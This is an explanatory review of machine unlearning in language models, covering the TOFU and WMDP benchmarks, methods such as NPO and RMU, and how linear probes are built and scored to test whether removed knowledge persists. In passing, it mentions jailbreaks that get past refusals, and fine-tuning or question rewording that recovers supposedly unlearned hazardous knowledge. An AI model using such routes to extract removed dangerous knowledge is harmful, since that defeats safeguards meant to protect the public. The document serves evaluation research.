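# Linear probes as predictors of knowledge recovery in unlearned language models

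## What is unlearning, and what does a linear probe measure?

Machine unlearning is further training or direct editing that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. Much of the current work concerns large language models, which are neural networks that produce text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, to find out whether those numbers still encode an answer the model has stopped giving. Developers need to know this to tell whether an unlearning method removed the knowledge or only hid it.

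### Why developers unlearn

Language models memorise parts of their training text, and some of that text is private. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs a memorised social security number. It also cites European and Californian privacy law, which requires services to delete a person's data on request. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng et al., 2024) describes the typical person making such a request as a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. Copyright raises a similar problem, and the usual example is a model that can reproduce passages of Harry Potter.

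The other motive for unlearning is to remove dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is concerned with knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Developers usually train their models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past the refusal. If unlearning really removed the knowledge, a jailbreak could not extract it.

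These motives lead to tasks of different difficulty. One person's biography is a short list of facts, whereas hazardous biology is spread across a literature, and Li and colleagues assume that the developer has only a sample of it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) similarly distinguishes removing data from controlling capabilities, and argues that the limits of unlearning are much more severe for controlling capabilities.

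### The models and the benchmarks

Every unlearning experiment divides the training data into a forget set, which holds the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which holds the knowledge to keep. The original model is trained on both. Applying an unlearning method to it produces the unlearned model, and each saved version, from one method with one set of training settings, is a checkpoint. The comparison also includes a retain-only model, which is trained without the forget set. Zhang and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as making the unlearned model behave like the retain-only model, as if the forget set had never been used in training. Retraining from scratch on the retain set would meet this goal perfectly, but it is too expensive for a large model, which is why cheaper unlearning methods exist.

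The retain-only model is a useful baseline because a model rarely scores zero on material it never learned. Maini and colleagues measured how much a model's answers about invented authors overlapped with the correct ones. Llama-2-7B, a model with about seven billion adjustable numbers, scored 0.36 out of 1 before it was trained on those authors, because a fluent answer shares phrases with the correct one. After training, it scored 0.98. An unlearned model that falls to 0.36 has therefore reached the score expected of a model that never learned about the authors.

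TOFU, one of the two benchmarks that matter most here, consists of questions and answers about fictitious authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, working from assigned details such as birthplace and genre. Researchers then fine-tune a model on these pairs, which means training it a little further on a small dataset. Because the authors are fictitious, the model can only have learned the facts about them from the fine-tuning data. The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Making a retain-only model takes little compute, since it only requires fine-tuning the same starting model on the remaining authors.

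The other benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), tests real knowledge. The version published in *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions to be closely related to dangerous knowledge without revealing it. Each question has four options, A to D, and the model's answer is the letter it scores highest, so random guessing would get about 25% right. WMDP has no retain-only model because models learn these facts during pretraining, the long first stage of training on web-scale text, and making a model without them would mean repeating that stage. Researchers usually compare the unlearned model's accuracy with the 25% expected from guessing instead, which is a rougher standard than TOFU offers.

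### Inside the model

Both the unlearning methods and the probes depend on how a language model computes its answer. Almost all current models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector that runs up through the stack at each token as the residual stream. A layer takes the stream as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

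stream after a layer = stream before it + what the layer computed

The attention part of each layer also carries information from one token's stream to another's. The stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

A hidden state, also called an activation, is the value of this stream for one token after one layer. An output layer turns the last hidden state into a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. The weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, whereas hidden states exist only while the model is processing a particular prompt.

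### How the main methods work

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, its error in predicting the training text. The crudest unlearning method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the forget set. Zhang and colleagues found that this soon wrecks the model, because the loss has no upper limit and training goes on pushing long after the answer has gone. Gradient difference adds a counterweight. It minimises

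−(loss on the forget set) + α · (loss on the retain set),

where α sets how strongly the developer protects other knowledge.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, tames the push itself. Let p be the probability the model now assigns to a forget-set answer and p₀ the probability the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average of

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where β is a positive constant. Once p is far below p₀ the expression is almost flat, so training stops pressing on answers that have already become improbable. As β approaches zero NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

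Refusal-style methods train the model to respond to forget-set questions with a new answer, such as "I do not know the answer", rather than training it directly against the old one.

All of these act on the model's output, but representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, acts on hidden states. The developer picks a layer and draws one random direction u, which stays fixed. On hazardous text, training pushes every hidden state h at that layer towards c·u, a long vector in that direction, by minimising ‖h − c·u‖². On harmless text, it keeps the hidden states near their original values. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues) shows that this steering lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it then generates. Li and colleagues found it enough to update the chosen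 layer and the two before it, which leaves the weights of every other layer unchanged.

### Why a score near chance settles little

RMU works well when judged by the model's answers. When Li and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B, an open model, accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

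A score of 31% means that, with this wording and format, the letter the model ranks highest is little better than a guess. The score fits equally well with the knowledge being gone and with the model having learned to answer badly whenever the subject comes up, a possibility Li and colleagues raise themselves. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that output tests measure a model's tendency to use what it has learned, and so miss knowledge it holds but does not use. They cite earlier work in which changing only the question format recovered information from a model that had supposedly unlearned Harry Potter.

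The form of the test matters too. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues for adding questions with free-form answers, because multiple choice cannot fully reflect how refusal-style methods perform. A model trained to write "I do not know" has had no particular training in how to rank four letters. Free-form answers can also mislead. Maini and colleagues note that a model can begin to answer wrongly while the probability it assigns to the right answer has not changed, which they call an illusion of forgetting.

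### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed a way to look past the output. Take the hidden state h at some layer and fit a classifier of the form

softmax(Wh + b).

Here W is a table of numbers with one row for each possible label, and b adds one number per label. For WMDP the labels are the four answer letters, so the probe computes four weighted sums of the entries of h and turns them into four probabilities. Fitting adjusts W and b to give the correct labels as much probability as possible on a set of training questions. The model stays frozen, so fitting the probe cannot add knowledge to it. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The fitting problem is also convex, so fitting cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

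The researcher then tests the probe on questions that were not used to fit it. If it picks the right answers, the answers are decodable from that layer, unless the probe has learned the task on its own. Researchers gauge this risk with control tasks, in which the labels are random.

Information can be present in a hidden state without being decodable by a linear probe. Alain and Bengio worked with image classifiers, where no layer can contain more information about the picture than the layer below it. Yet in ResNet-50, an object-recognition network, the error of their probes fell from 94% near the bottom to 31% near the top, because the upper layers had rearranged the information into a form that weighted sums can separate. When a linear probe fails, then, the answer may be absent from the hidden state, or it may be there in a form that weighted sums cannot pick out.

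### Output, activations and weights

The model's own output layer has the same form as a probe. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, write it as softmax(WR + b), where R is the last hidden state, and W and b now have a row for every token in the vocabulary. Any procedure that turns hidden states into an answer is a readout, so the output layer is one readout among many. It can miss an answer that the hidden states encode. For example, if moving the hidden state in a certain direction raises every token's logit by the same amount, softmax cancels the change and the output stays the same. An answer encoded along that direction would therefore not affect the output, but a newly fitted probe could still detect it. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that leakage through the output can fall to zero while the hidden states keep any amount of information about the answer.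 Whether a particular unlearning method produces this gap has to be measured.

Deeb and Roger built a model in which unlearning almost certainly lowers the accuracy of the model's answers without lowering the accuracy of a probe. They taught a 32-layer model random birth dates while training only its lower half, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. Then they froze the lower half and ran gradient difference, an unlearning method, on the upper half alone. Accuracy on the forget set dropped to 32%. The hidden states leaving the lower half were exactly the same as before, so any probe that worked there before unlearning would work just as well afterward.

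A second gap lies between the activations and the weights. A probe is fitted to whatever the weights happen to produce on a chosen set of prompts. Suppose a late layer holds a fact in its weights, and an earlier layer now feeds it noise. The fact will not appear in any hidden state for those prompts, though the weights that encode it are untouched. RMU could easily have this effect, given how few layers it changes. Deeb and Roger accordingly define removal in terms of the weights. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer if and only if

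I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells about another. Someone who held the unlearned weights, and could analyse them without limit, would still do no better than chance at naming the answer.

Nobody can check that condition directly in a model with billions of weights. Researchers can instead fine-tune the unlearned model and see whether forgotten answers come back, a test known as relearning. Fine-tuning changes the weights and can reactivate parts of the network that unlearning had cut off. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), an early survey of such checks, lists relearning and latent knowledge, which probes measure, as separate tests.

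Linear probes and fine-tuning can give different results. Li and colleagues fitted linear probes to every layer of their RMU models, got accuracy only slightly above chance, and concluded that RMU does more than hide the knowledge. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned Li and colleagues' released Zephyr-7B model on some of the WMDP questions. This restored most of the lost accuracy on other WMDP questions, chosen so that the fine-tuning questions would not reveal their answers.

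Probes could still be useful as a warning despite one such case, because a probe that fails on RMU may still rank other checkpoints correctly. A warning that takes little compute would be worth having, since a serious relearning test means fine-tuning each checkpoint many times with different settings. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that audits of a model's internals have so far been checked only against the same model's behaviour at the same moment, and they ask whether any internal signal predicts what later training will bring back. For linear probes, the question is whether a probe's accuracy on an unlearned checkpoint, measured before anyone has tried to recover the knowledge, predicts how much will return.

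## How is a probe trained and scored on an unlearned model?

A probe's accuracy depends on the prompts, the token and layer that the activations come from, and how researchers split the questions into training and test sets. Two researchers can therefore report different accuracies for the same checkpoint. They have to settle these choices before they can test whether accuracy predicts recovery.

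### The procedure

The biology part of WMDP, for example, contains 1,273 questions by Li and colleagues' count. Each prompt opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about biology, then gives the question, its four options and the word "Answer:". The model processes each prompt once without generating any text. At every layer, the researcher saves the hidden state of one token, usually the last. Each token in these models receives information only from the tokens before it, so the last token is the safest place to look for something that depends on the question and all four options. The output layer also produces the answer letter from this position. A 7-billion-parameter model such as Zephyr-7B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so the result is 32 tables of 1,273 rows and 4,096 columns.

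The last token is not always the best one to probe. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a maths or programming problem. They tried several of the formatting tokens that follow the user's question and reported that the probes were sensitive to which one they used.

Next the researcher splits the questions. An 80/20 split leaves 1,018 for training and 255 for testing. For each layer, fitting the probe to the training questions means minimising

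−Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖²,

where hᵢ is the hidden state for question i, yᵢ is the correct letter and W is the probe's table of weights. The first term is large when the probe gives correct letters a low probability. The second, called L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which probes for the intermediate steps of reasoning tasks, follows this recipe with one regularised classifier per layer, an 80/20 split and accuracy on the test part.

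The penalty matters because the probe has more weights than training questions. For each letter, it fits 4,096 weights and a constant. Requiring the correct letter to score 1 and the others 0 on every training question gives each letter 1,018 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns. Unless some hidden states are exact combinations of others, these equations have a solution for any labels, even random ones. An unregularised probe can therefore reach 100% on its training questions whether or not the model knows any biology. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, also had more weights than training examples when they probed Llama-2-7B after training it on random labels to make it forget various tasks. They used L2 regularisation and early stopping, which halts the fitting when results on a separate validation set stop improving.

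A fixed λ can make the comparison between an original and an unlearned model unfair. If hidden states become ten times longer, weights one tenth the size give the same predictions, but the penalty on them is a hundred times smaller. RMU lengthens hidden states on hazardous text by design. Researchers can reduce the problem by standardising each of the 4,096 columns (subtracting its mean over the training questions and dividing by its standard deviation). They can also tune λ separately for each model. Lugoloobi and colleagues set aside 20% of their training data for validation and tried eight penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 10,000. They chose the penalty, layer and token position by validation score, then ran the selected probe on the test set once.

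### What the probe predicts

Li and colleagues trained their probes to predict the option letter. Because the letters are arbitrary, the right one can be decoded at the last token only if the model has compared the options, identified the correct one and carried its letter forward to that token. A score well above chance is good evidence that the model still uses the fact, provided the answer cannot be guessed from the options alone. A score at chance is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost the fact or may only have stopped comparing the options. It may also hold the answer in a form suited to free text, which is why Reisizadeh and colleagues train text decoders on hidden states.

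*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) uses the same four-letter design but trains the probe on the model's output logits. Because the logits come from the end of the network, this probe would miss an answer that can be decoded from a middle layer but not from the last one.

Other probes classify a given answer as correct or incorrect. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, built such a probe as part of a framework that relates what a model knows to what its training data contained. They worked with OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and their protocol runs as follows:

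1. For each question, write two inputs, one that ends with a correct answer and one that ends with an incorrect answer.
2. Take the incorrect answer from the model's own responses, or at random from the remaining options if the model gave no incorrect response.
3. Save the hidden state of the last token at every layer, standardise it, and fit one logistic regression per layer to separate correct from incorrect.
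4. Choose the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.
5. On the test questions, report the average probability that the chosen probe gives to the correct answers.

The final score is a mean probability, not an accuracy, so a probe that gave 0.8 to every answer, right or wrong, would score 80%. Because the training data contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, a probe that learned no difference between them should score around 50%. That is the rough baseline here, compared with 25% in the letter design.

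Even 50% may be too low a baseline. OLMo 2 7B scored 61% on one set of questions about events after its release. Step 2 may be part of the reason. The model assigns high probability to the wrong answers it generated, but not to many of the correct answers. A probe could then separate the two by probability, even if the model contains no knowledge of the fact. Ye and colleagues had also dropped every question in this set that any of their models had answered correctly, which would strengthen the effect. An unlearned model that answers nearly every question wrongly would create the same conditions, so its LUMOS score needs to be compared with that of a retain-only model.

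A variant of this design scores every candidate answer and picks the highest, so it can again be evaluated by ordinary accuracy, with a chance level of 25% for four options. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) score answers using a single direction in the hidden states, computed as the average difference between correct and incorrect answers. They also tried the difference between a correct answer and no answer. That direction mostly captured what they call "answer-ness", the change that any appended text produces, and was much worse at picking the right answer.

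A probe that classifies answers tests recognition, because the prompt supplies the answer's text. The model does not have to link that text to a letter, so the probe can succeed where a letter probe fails. It is also more likely to rely on superficial cues, such as correct answers being longer or more carefully worded than wrong ones.

A probe can also predict something that the prompt leaves out. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trains a probe to predict hidden symbols in an artificial grammar, where rules turn those symbols into visible text. Fine-tuning used only some of the rules, and the paper calls the others deleted. The probe is trained on sequences that contain only kept rules, then tested on sequences that contain a deleted rule for the same symbol. High accuracy shows that the model still represents the deleted rules, and in the same way as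 the kept ones. Low accuracy could mean that the representation is gone or has changed form.

A probe that names the answer is harder to apply to ordinary facts, because it has one row of weights per label and can't learn to predict a label that is missing from its training examples. With TOFU, a researcher could train a probe to name an invented author's genre, since many authors share a genre, but not the title of the author's first novel.

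Unsupervised probes do without labels during fitting. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* used one kind, contrast-consistent search, on a Llama-2 model that had supposedly unlearned Harry Potter. The method presents each two-choice question twice, once with each answer. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities the probe gives to the two versions being true. Fitting minimises

(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)².

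The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second discourages the probe from assigning one half to both. The formula does not indicate which answer is true, so the researchers used the training labels only to decide which end of the probe's scale meant "correct". A probe fitted this way cannot memorise labels, which makes a high score on new questions more convincing. A low score is weak evidence, because many features other than truth differ consistently between two versions of a question. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* suggests that this is why the probes on the unlearned model were unstable, with probes at some layers scoring far below the model's own answers.

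### Splitting by fact

Most of these designs can produce several rows from one fact. The rows may be paraphrases of a question, the same question with different candidate answers, or hidden states from several tokens. If the researcher shuffles all the rows before splitting them, the same fact will often appear in both the training and test sets. With 4,096 dimensions, a probe can learn from a training row that the answer to a certain question is C, then predict C for a paraphrase in the test set. Because unlearned models still encode what a question is about, the probe would score well even on a model that had lost every answer.

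The remedy is to put each fact entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem, because it probes many strongly correlated hidden states from each chain of reasoning. It divides the questions into five groups, or folds, and scores each fold with a probe trained on the other four, so no probe is tested on a chain it was trained on.

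Separate questions can also share a fact. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas found that in some of their datasets test questions also appeared in the training set, and left them out of the evaluation. Shared facts are harder to spot than repeated text. In TOFU, one answer about an author may mention the birthplace that another question asks for, so a safe split keeps all the questions about an author together. WMDP's biology questions draw on a collection of research papers, and several questions could come from the same paper. A cautious researcher could hold out an entire topic, such as the 233 questions on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, and train on the other topics.

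Holding out whole authors reduces the amount of independent evidence. Holding out four of the 20 authors in TOFU's largest forget set leaves 80 test pairs, but if the model has forgotten one of the four more thoroughly than the others, a quarter of those pairs are affected together. Five-fold cross-validation makes better use of the data because each author is held out once.

### How far above chance is enough?

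Suppose a probe has learned nothing useful and guesses among four letters. Its accuracy on n separate test questions will vary around 25% with a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / n).

For the 255 test questions in the example, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the score will fall within 1.96 standard errors of 25%, or between 19.7% and 30.3%. A probe accuracy of 29% is therefore no evidence that the answers are decodable. It doesn't show that they are absent either, since a probe with a true accuracy of 34% could score 29% on a test of this size.

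Whether a score is distinguishable from chance depends on the number of questions as well as the score. After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on the full set of 1,273 biology questions, which is about five standard errors above chance. Leftover knowledge or clues in the options were therefore still influencing its answers. If a probe scored 31.2% on 255 questions, it would be only 2.3 standard errors above chance.

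Ranking checkpoints by probe accuracy is noisier than scoring one checkpoint. If the errors on two checkpoints are independent, the difference between two scores near chance has a standard error of 3.8 points, so only gaps above about 7.5 points are distinguishable from noise. Testing both checkpoints on the same questions may reduce the standard error somewhat. Noise in the probe scores also weakens their measured correlation with later recovery, so a small test set can hide a real relationship.

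### Choosing the layer

The calculation so far is for one probe, but the researcher has 32. Suppose none of them has learned anything, and the researcher tests them all and reports the best score. If the scores were independent, the highest would average 2.07 standard errors above chance, which is 30.6% on 255 questions. More than half the time, at least one layer's probe would score above 30.3%, the upper limit for a single probe. The table gives the same figures for three ways of using the 1,273 questions. Li and colleagues used the even split. The last row treats the five folds as a single test, which is only approximate because their training sets overlap.

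| Split | Test questions | Standard error at chance | 95% range at chance | Average best of 32 independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% training, 20% test | 255 | 2.7 points | 19.7–30.3% | 30.6% |
| Half training, half test | 636 | 1.7 points | 21.6–28.4% | 28.6% |
| Five folds, every question tested once | 1,273 | 1.2 points | 22.6–27.4% | 27.5% |

Real layers are not independent, because each one adds to the same residual stream and neighbouring layers hold similar information. If 32 layers behaved like eight independent ones, the average best score on 255 questions would be 28.9%. Researchers can estimate the inflation for a particular model by repeating the procedure with shuffled labels.

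A validation set avoids the inflation. The researcher sets aside perhaps 204 of the 1,018 training questions, picks the layer that does best on them, and reports that layer's accuracy on the test questions. The layer may have done best partly by luck, but that luck will not carry over to new questions. This leaves 814 questions for fitting, and a validation score based on 204 questions has a standard error of three points, so the procedure will sometimes miss the best layer. Tuning more settings makes this worse, since 32 layers and eight penalty strengths already give 256 candidates for each token position.

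Fixing the layer in advance is simpler. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas used the fifth layer from the end throughout, after finding similar accuracy at all but the very early and very late layers. But unlearning may change which layer makes an answer easiest to decode, so a layer that works for the original model can work poorly on an unlearned checkpoint.

### Reading a layer profile

A layer profile plots probe accuracy against depth, with a separate probe fitted at each layer. In the letter design, accuracy must start at chance because every prompt ends with the same token, whose vector before the first layer is identical for every question. In a model that knows the answers, accuracy rises once the layers have combined the question, the options and the relevant fact.

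The layer where an unlearned model's profile diverges from the original's shows how far up the network the answer survives. Deeb and Roger froze the lower half of their model, so the two profiles could separate only above the middle, whereas Li and colleagues found that the profile after RMU stays near chance at every layer. If accuracy is high at a single layer but at chance in the layers on either side, the high score is probably noise, because neighbouring layers share much of their information.

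The way probe accuracy changes across layers differs a good deal between studies. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of probes that identify the token at each position is high in the earliest layers, falls to its lowest around the middle, then partly recovers before declining again near the end. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with depth in two maths models. Armstrong and colleagues found the best layer about two thirds of the way up in five models, but they tested no layers much below 60% of the depth, so they could not have found an earlier peak.

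To compare checkpoints, researchers usually reduce the profile to one number. If they want to know whether the answer is decodable at any layer, they can use the best layer's accuracy. *Two Timescales of Forgetting* reports the largest test accuracy over layers for this reason. The inflation from choosing the highest score matters less there because researchers can generate as many test sequences as they want from an artificial grammar. The average over all layers is less sensitive to one lucky score, but it includes early layers where no answer could have formed yet. The average over the last few layers is closest to what the model can express, but it misses answers that are decodable only in the middle layers.

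These summaries can differ for the same change. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes an edit to Pythia-70M, a very small language model, that removed the direction a probe used to detect memorised text at one layer. The probe's signal at that layer, measured as a gap in scores, fell by 75%, from 0.643 to 0.161. The average over the layers fell by only 40%, from 0.323 to 0.193, because later layers partly rebuilt the signal.

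The choice of summary can reverse a ranking. For example, one checkpoint's probes might reach 60% at eight middle layers and 25% at the other 24, while another's reach 40% at every layer. The first checkpoint scores higher by best layer (60% to 40%), but the second scores higher by average (40% to 34%) and by the last eight layers (40% to 25%). A researcher who measured recovery first and then picked the summary that matched it best would repeat the best-layer error on a larger scale, so a fair test of prediction requires choosing the summary before measuring recovery.

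## How much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe or the questions?

A probe can score well above chance on a model that has lost the knowledge. The probe may have memorised material that appears in both the training and test sets, or learned from cues in the wording of the questions. To estimate how much these effects contribute to the score, researchers run the same kind of probe in a setting where the knowledge cannot help and compare the two scores.

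### Control tasks

The best-known comparison of this kind comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. The linear probe was right 97.2% of the time, either because ELMo encodes parts of speech or because the probe had learned which part of speech goes with which word.

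To find out, Hewitt and Liang built a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, whatever the sentence. A probe can learn such tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The selectivity of a probe is then

accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The linear probe scored 71.2% on the random tags, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored slightly higher on the real tags (97.3%), but it also scored 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. A probe that can memorise that much would score well on almost any hidden states that identify the word, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

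Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which makes it easier for a probe to memorise. A researcher who picks the layer with the highest accuracy in an unlearned model could likewise be choosing one where the probe memorises more easily, if the same facts appear in the training and test sets.

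### Two objections

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the question that control tasks are meant to answer. They call the choice between a probe that reads the representation and a probe that has learned the task a "false dichotomy". In their account, probing is a way to estimate mutual information. If T is the label and R the hidden state, then

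I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. Nobody can calculate the second term directly, but a probe's expected loss on new data is never below it. Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information. A better probe has a lower loss and gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex it is.

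This advice is good for someone who wants to know whether an answer is present in any form. For facts, though, mutual information cannot distinguish a model that stores the answer from one that doesn't. Pimentel and colleagues prove that hidden states contain exactly as much information about a label as the original sentence, as long as different sentences produce different hidden states. Suppose the question is where a certain author was born. A probe that had already learned every author's birthplace could identify the author from the hidden state and supply the answer, even if the model had never encountered that author. A probe's accuracy therefore reflects the model's knowledge only if the probe hasn't learned the answers itself, so the test facts must be absent from the probe's training data.

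*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) raises a more practical problem, which is that control accuracy depends on how easily the probe can tell words apart in the hidden states, as well as on its ability to memorise. If control accuracy measured only memorisation, it would be the same whichever model the hidden states came from. The paper compares GPT-2, an early transformer, with a copy whose weights were reset to random values. A linear probe's accuracy on random labels was 48.8% on GPT-2 and 35.8% on the reset copy. With a small neural network as the probe, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7%.

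Unlearning could lower a probe's control accuracy, which is its accuracy when trained on random labels. RMU pushes the hidden states on hazardous text towards a single direction, which may make questions harder to tell apart and random labels harder to memorise. Suppose a probe's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% after unlearning, while its control accuracy falls from 50% to 30%. Selectivity, the difference between the two, is 30 points both times. A researcher who reported only selectivity would miss the drop, so reporting both accuracies is safer.

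### Random labels and new facts

Most words in a test set also occur in the training set, so a probe can memorise their random tags. Facts can be kept apart. Hewitt and Liang point out that control accuracy has a ceiling: a probe can get every item right that it met in training, but it can only guess the rest. If r is the share of test items that also appeared in training and c is the accuracy expected from guessing, the ceiling is

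r + (1 − r) · c.

When questions have four options and no fact appears in both the training and test sets, r is zero and the ceiling on control accuracy is 25%, because the training set contains no information about the random letter assigned to a new question. Selectivity is then accuracy minus 25 points, which the researcher could calculate without a control task. Subtracting a measured control accuracy instead of 25 points adds noise.

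Control tasks become useful again when content from the training questions recurs in the test questions. If a quarter of the test questions are paraphrases of training questions, the ceiling on control accuracy rises to 44%. To detect this overlap, a researcher can give each fact one random letter, use that letter as the label for all the fact's paraphrases, and train the probe as before. Control accuracy near 25% suggests that the split is clean, whereas 40% would indicate a serious leak. In TOFU, authors tend to recur, so all questions about the same author would get the same random label.

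Splitting by question does not remove every pattern shared by the training and test sets. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* labels each hidden state in a chain of reasoning by whether inserting it into a prompt for a direct answer makes the model answer correctly. The study splits by question, but the same token positions recur in every chain, and states from early positions succeed more often. A probe could therefore score well by detecting position alone.

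The study addresses this with two control tasks. One gives all states at a given position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the control probes reached average AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.55, compared with 0.84 for the real probe and 0.5 for a coin toss. Position therefore explains part of the real probe's score, but much less than all of it.

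The shuffled version would suit TOFU. Suppose a probe predicts an invented author's genre, and authors from some countries tend to write in certain genres. Shuffling the genres among authors from the same country would preserve that pattern while removing the facts about individuals. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels still scored above chance, that much of the real probe's accuracy could come from the author's country.

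Another safeguard is to exclude the forget set from the probe's training data, as *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* does with deleted grammar rules. For TOFU, this would mean training the genre probe on retained authors and testing it on forgotten ones, so that it could not have memorised anything about the authors in the test.

### Taking away the knowledge

Training a probe on random labels can show whether it memorises, but not whether it uses clues in the questions, because random labels are unrelated to both the clues and the facts. For example, if correct options tend to be longer than wrong ones, a probe can learn that from one set of questions and use it on another. To measure how much such clues help, a researcher needs to keep the real labels and remove the knowledge.

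The most direct way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe or the questions is to run it on a retain-only model, which is trained without the forgotten data. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting by Rewriting* that an unlearned model shouldn't be expected to score zero, because a probe can often find a forgotten class of images in a model that never saw it if the class resembles others the model knows. They therefore retrain several models without the forgotten data, using different random seeds, and probe each one at every layer. The scores form a band, and they call the distance between an unlearned model's score and the band's average the ProbeGap. A score far above the band suggests that the unlearning method hid the data, while a score far below it means that the method erased more than retraining would have, which is also detectable.

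Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried this on small image classifiers, using 14 methods to make them forget the digit 3 and five retrained models for comparison. Almost every method reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0.6% or less. Deleting the output unit for that class did too, but left every probe score unchanged. None of the approximate methods scored within the band on every probe.

Retraining a large language model from scratch is usually impossible because, according to *FIT to Forget* (2026), the pretraining data are unavailable. *FIT to Forget* uses synthetic data instead. It first confirms that the starting model scores low on both the forget and retain parts, then fine-tunes one model on both parts and a reference model on the retain part alone. TOFU uses much the same method. WMDP has no such reference model, so researchers have to use weaker controls.

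One baseline is a model with random weights. Its hidden states still depend on the prompt, so a probe can do surprisingly well on them. Li, Cotterell and Sachan's linear probe identified parts of speech with 38.8% accuracy on a copy of GPT-2 with reset weights, although always choosing the most common tag would have scored only 12.6%. For factual questions, an untrained model shows how much a probe can get from the words alone. Beating this baseline doesn't show that a trained model knows the fact, because the model can also represent that an option sounds implausible or carelessly worded, and a probe could use that instead.

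Researchers can test for clues in the answer options by removing the question from every prompt, running the unlearned model on the four options alone, and training and testing a new probe. If accuracy is 40% with the question and 36% without it, the question adds only four percentage points.

This comparison resembles a measure that Pimentel and colleagues call gain. They apply a "control function" that discards part of the hidden state, then estimate how much information about the label is lost. In their experiments, the control function kept only the word's identity. When the label was part of speech, the full hidden states of BERT, another early transformer, gave higher information estimates than this control in only five of eleven languages, so high accuracy had come largely from knowing which word it was.

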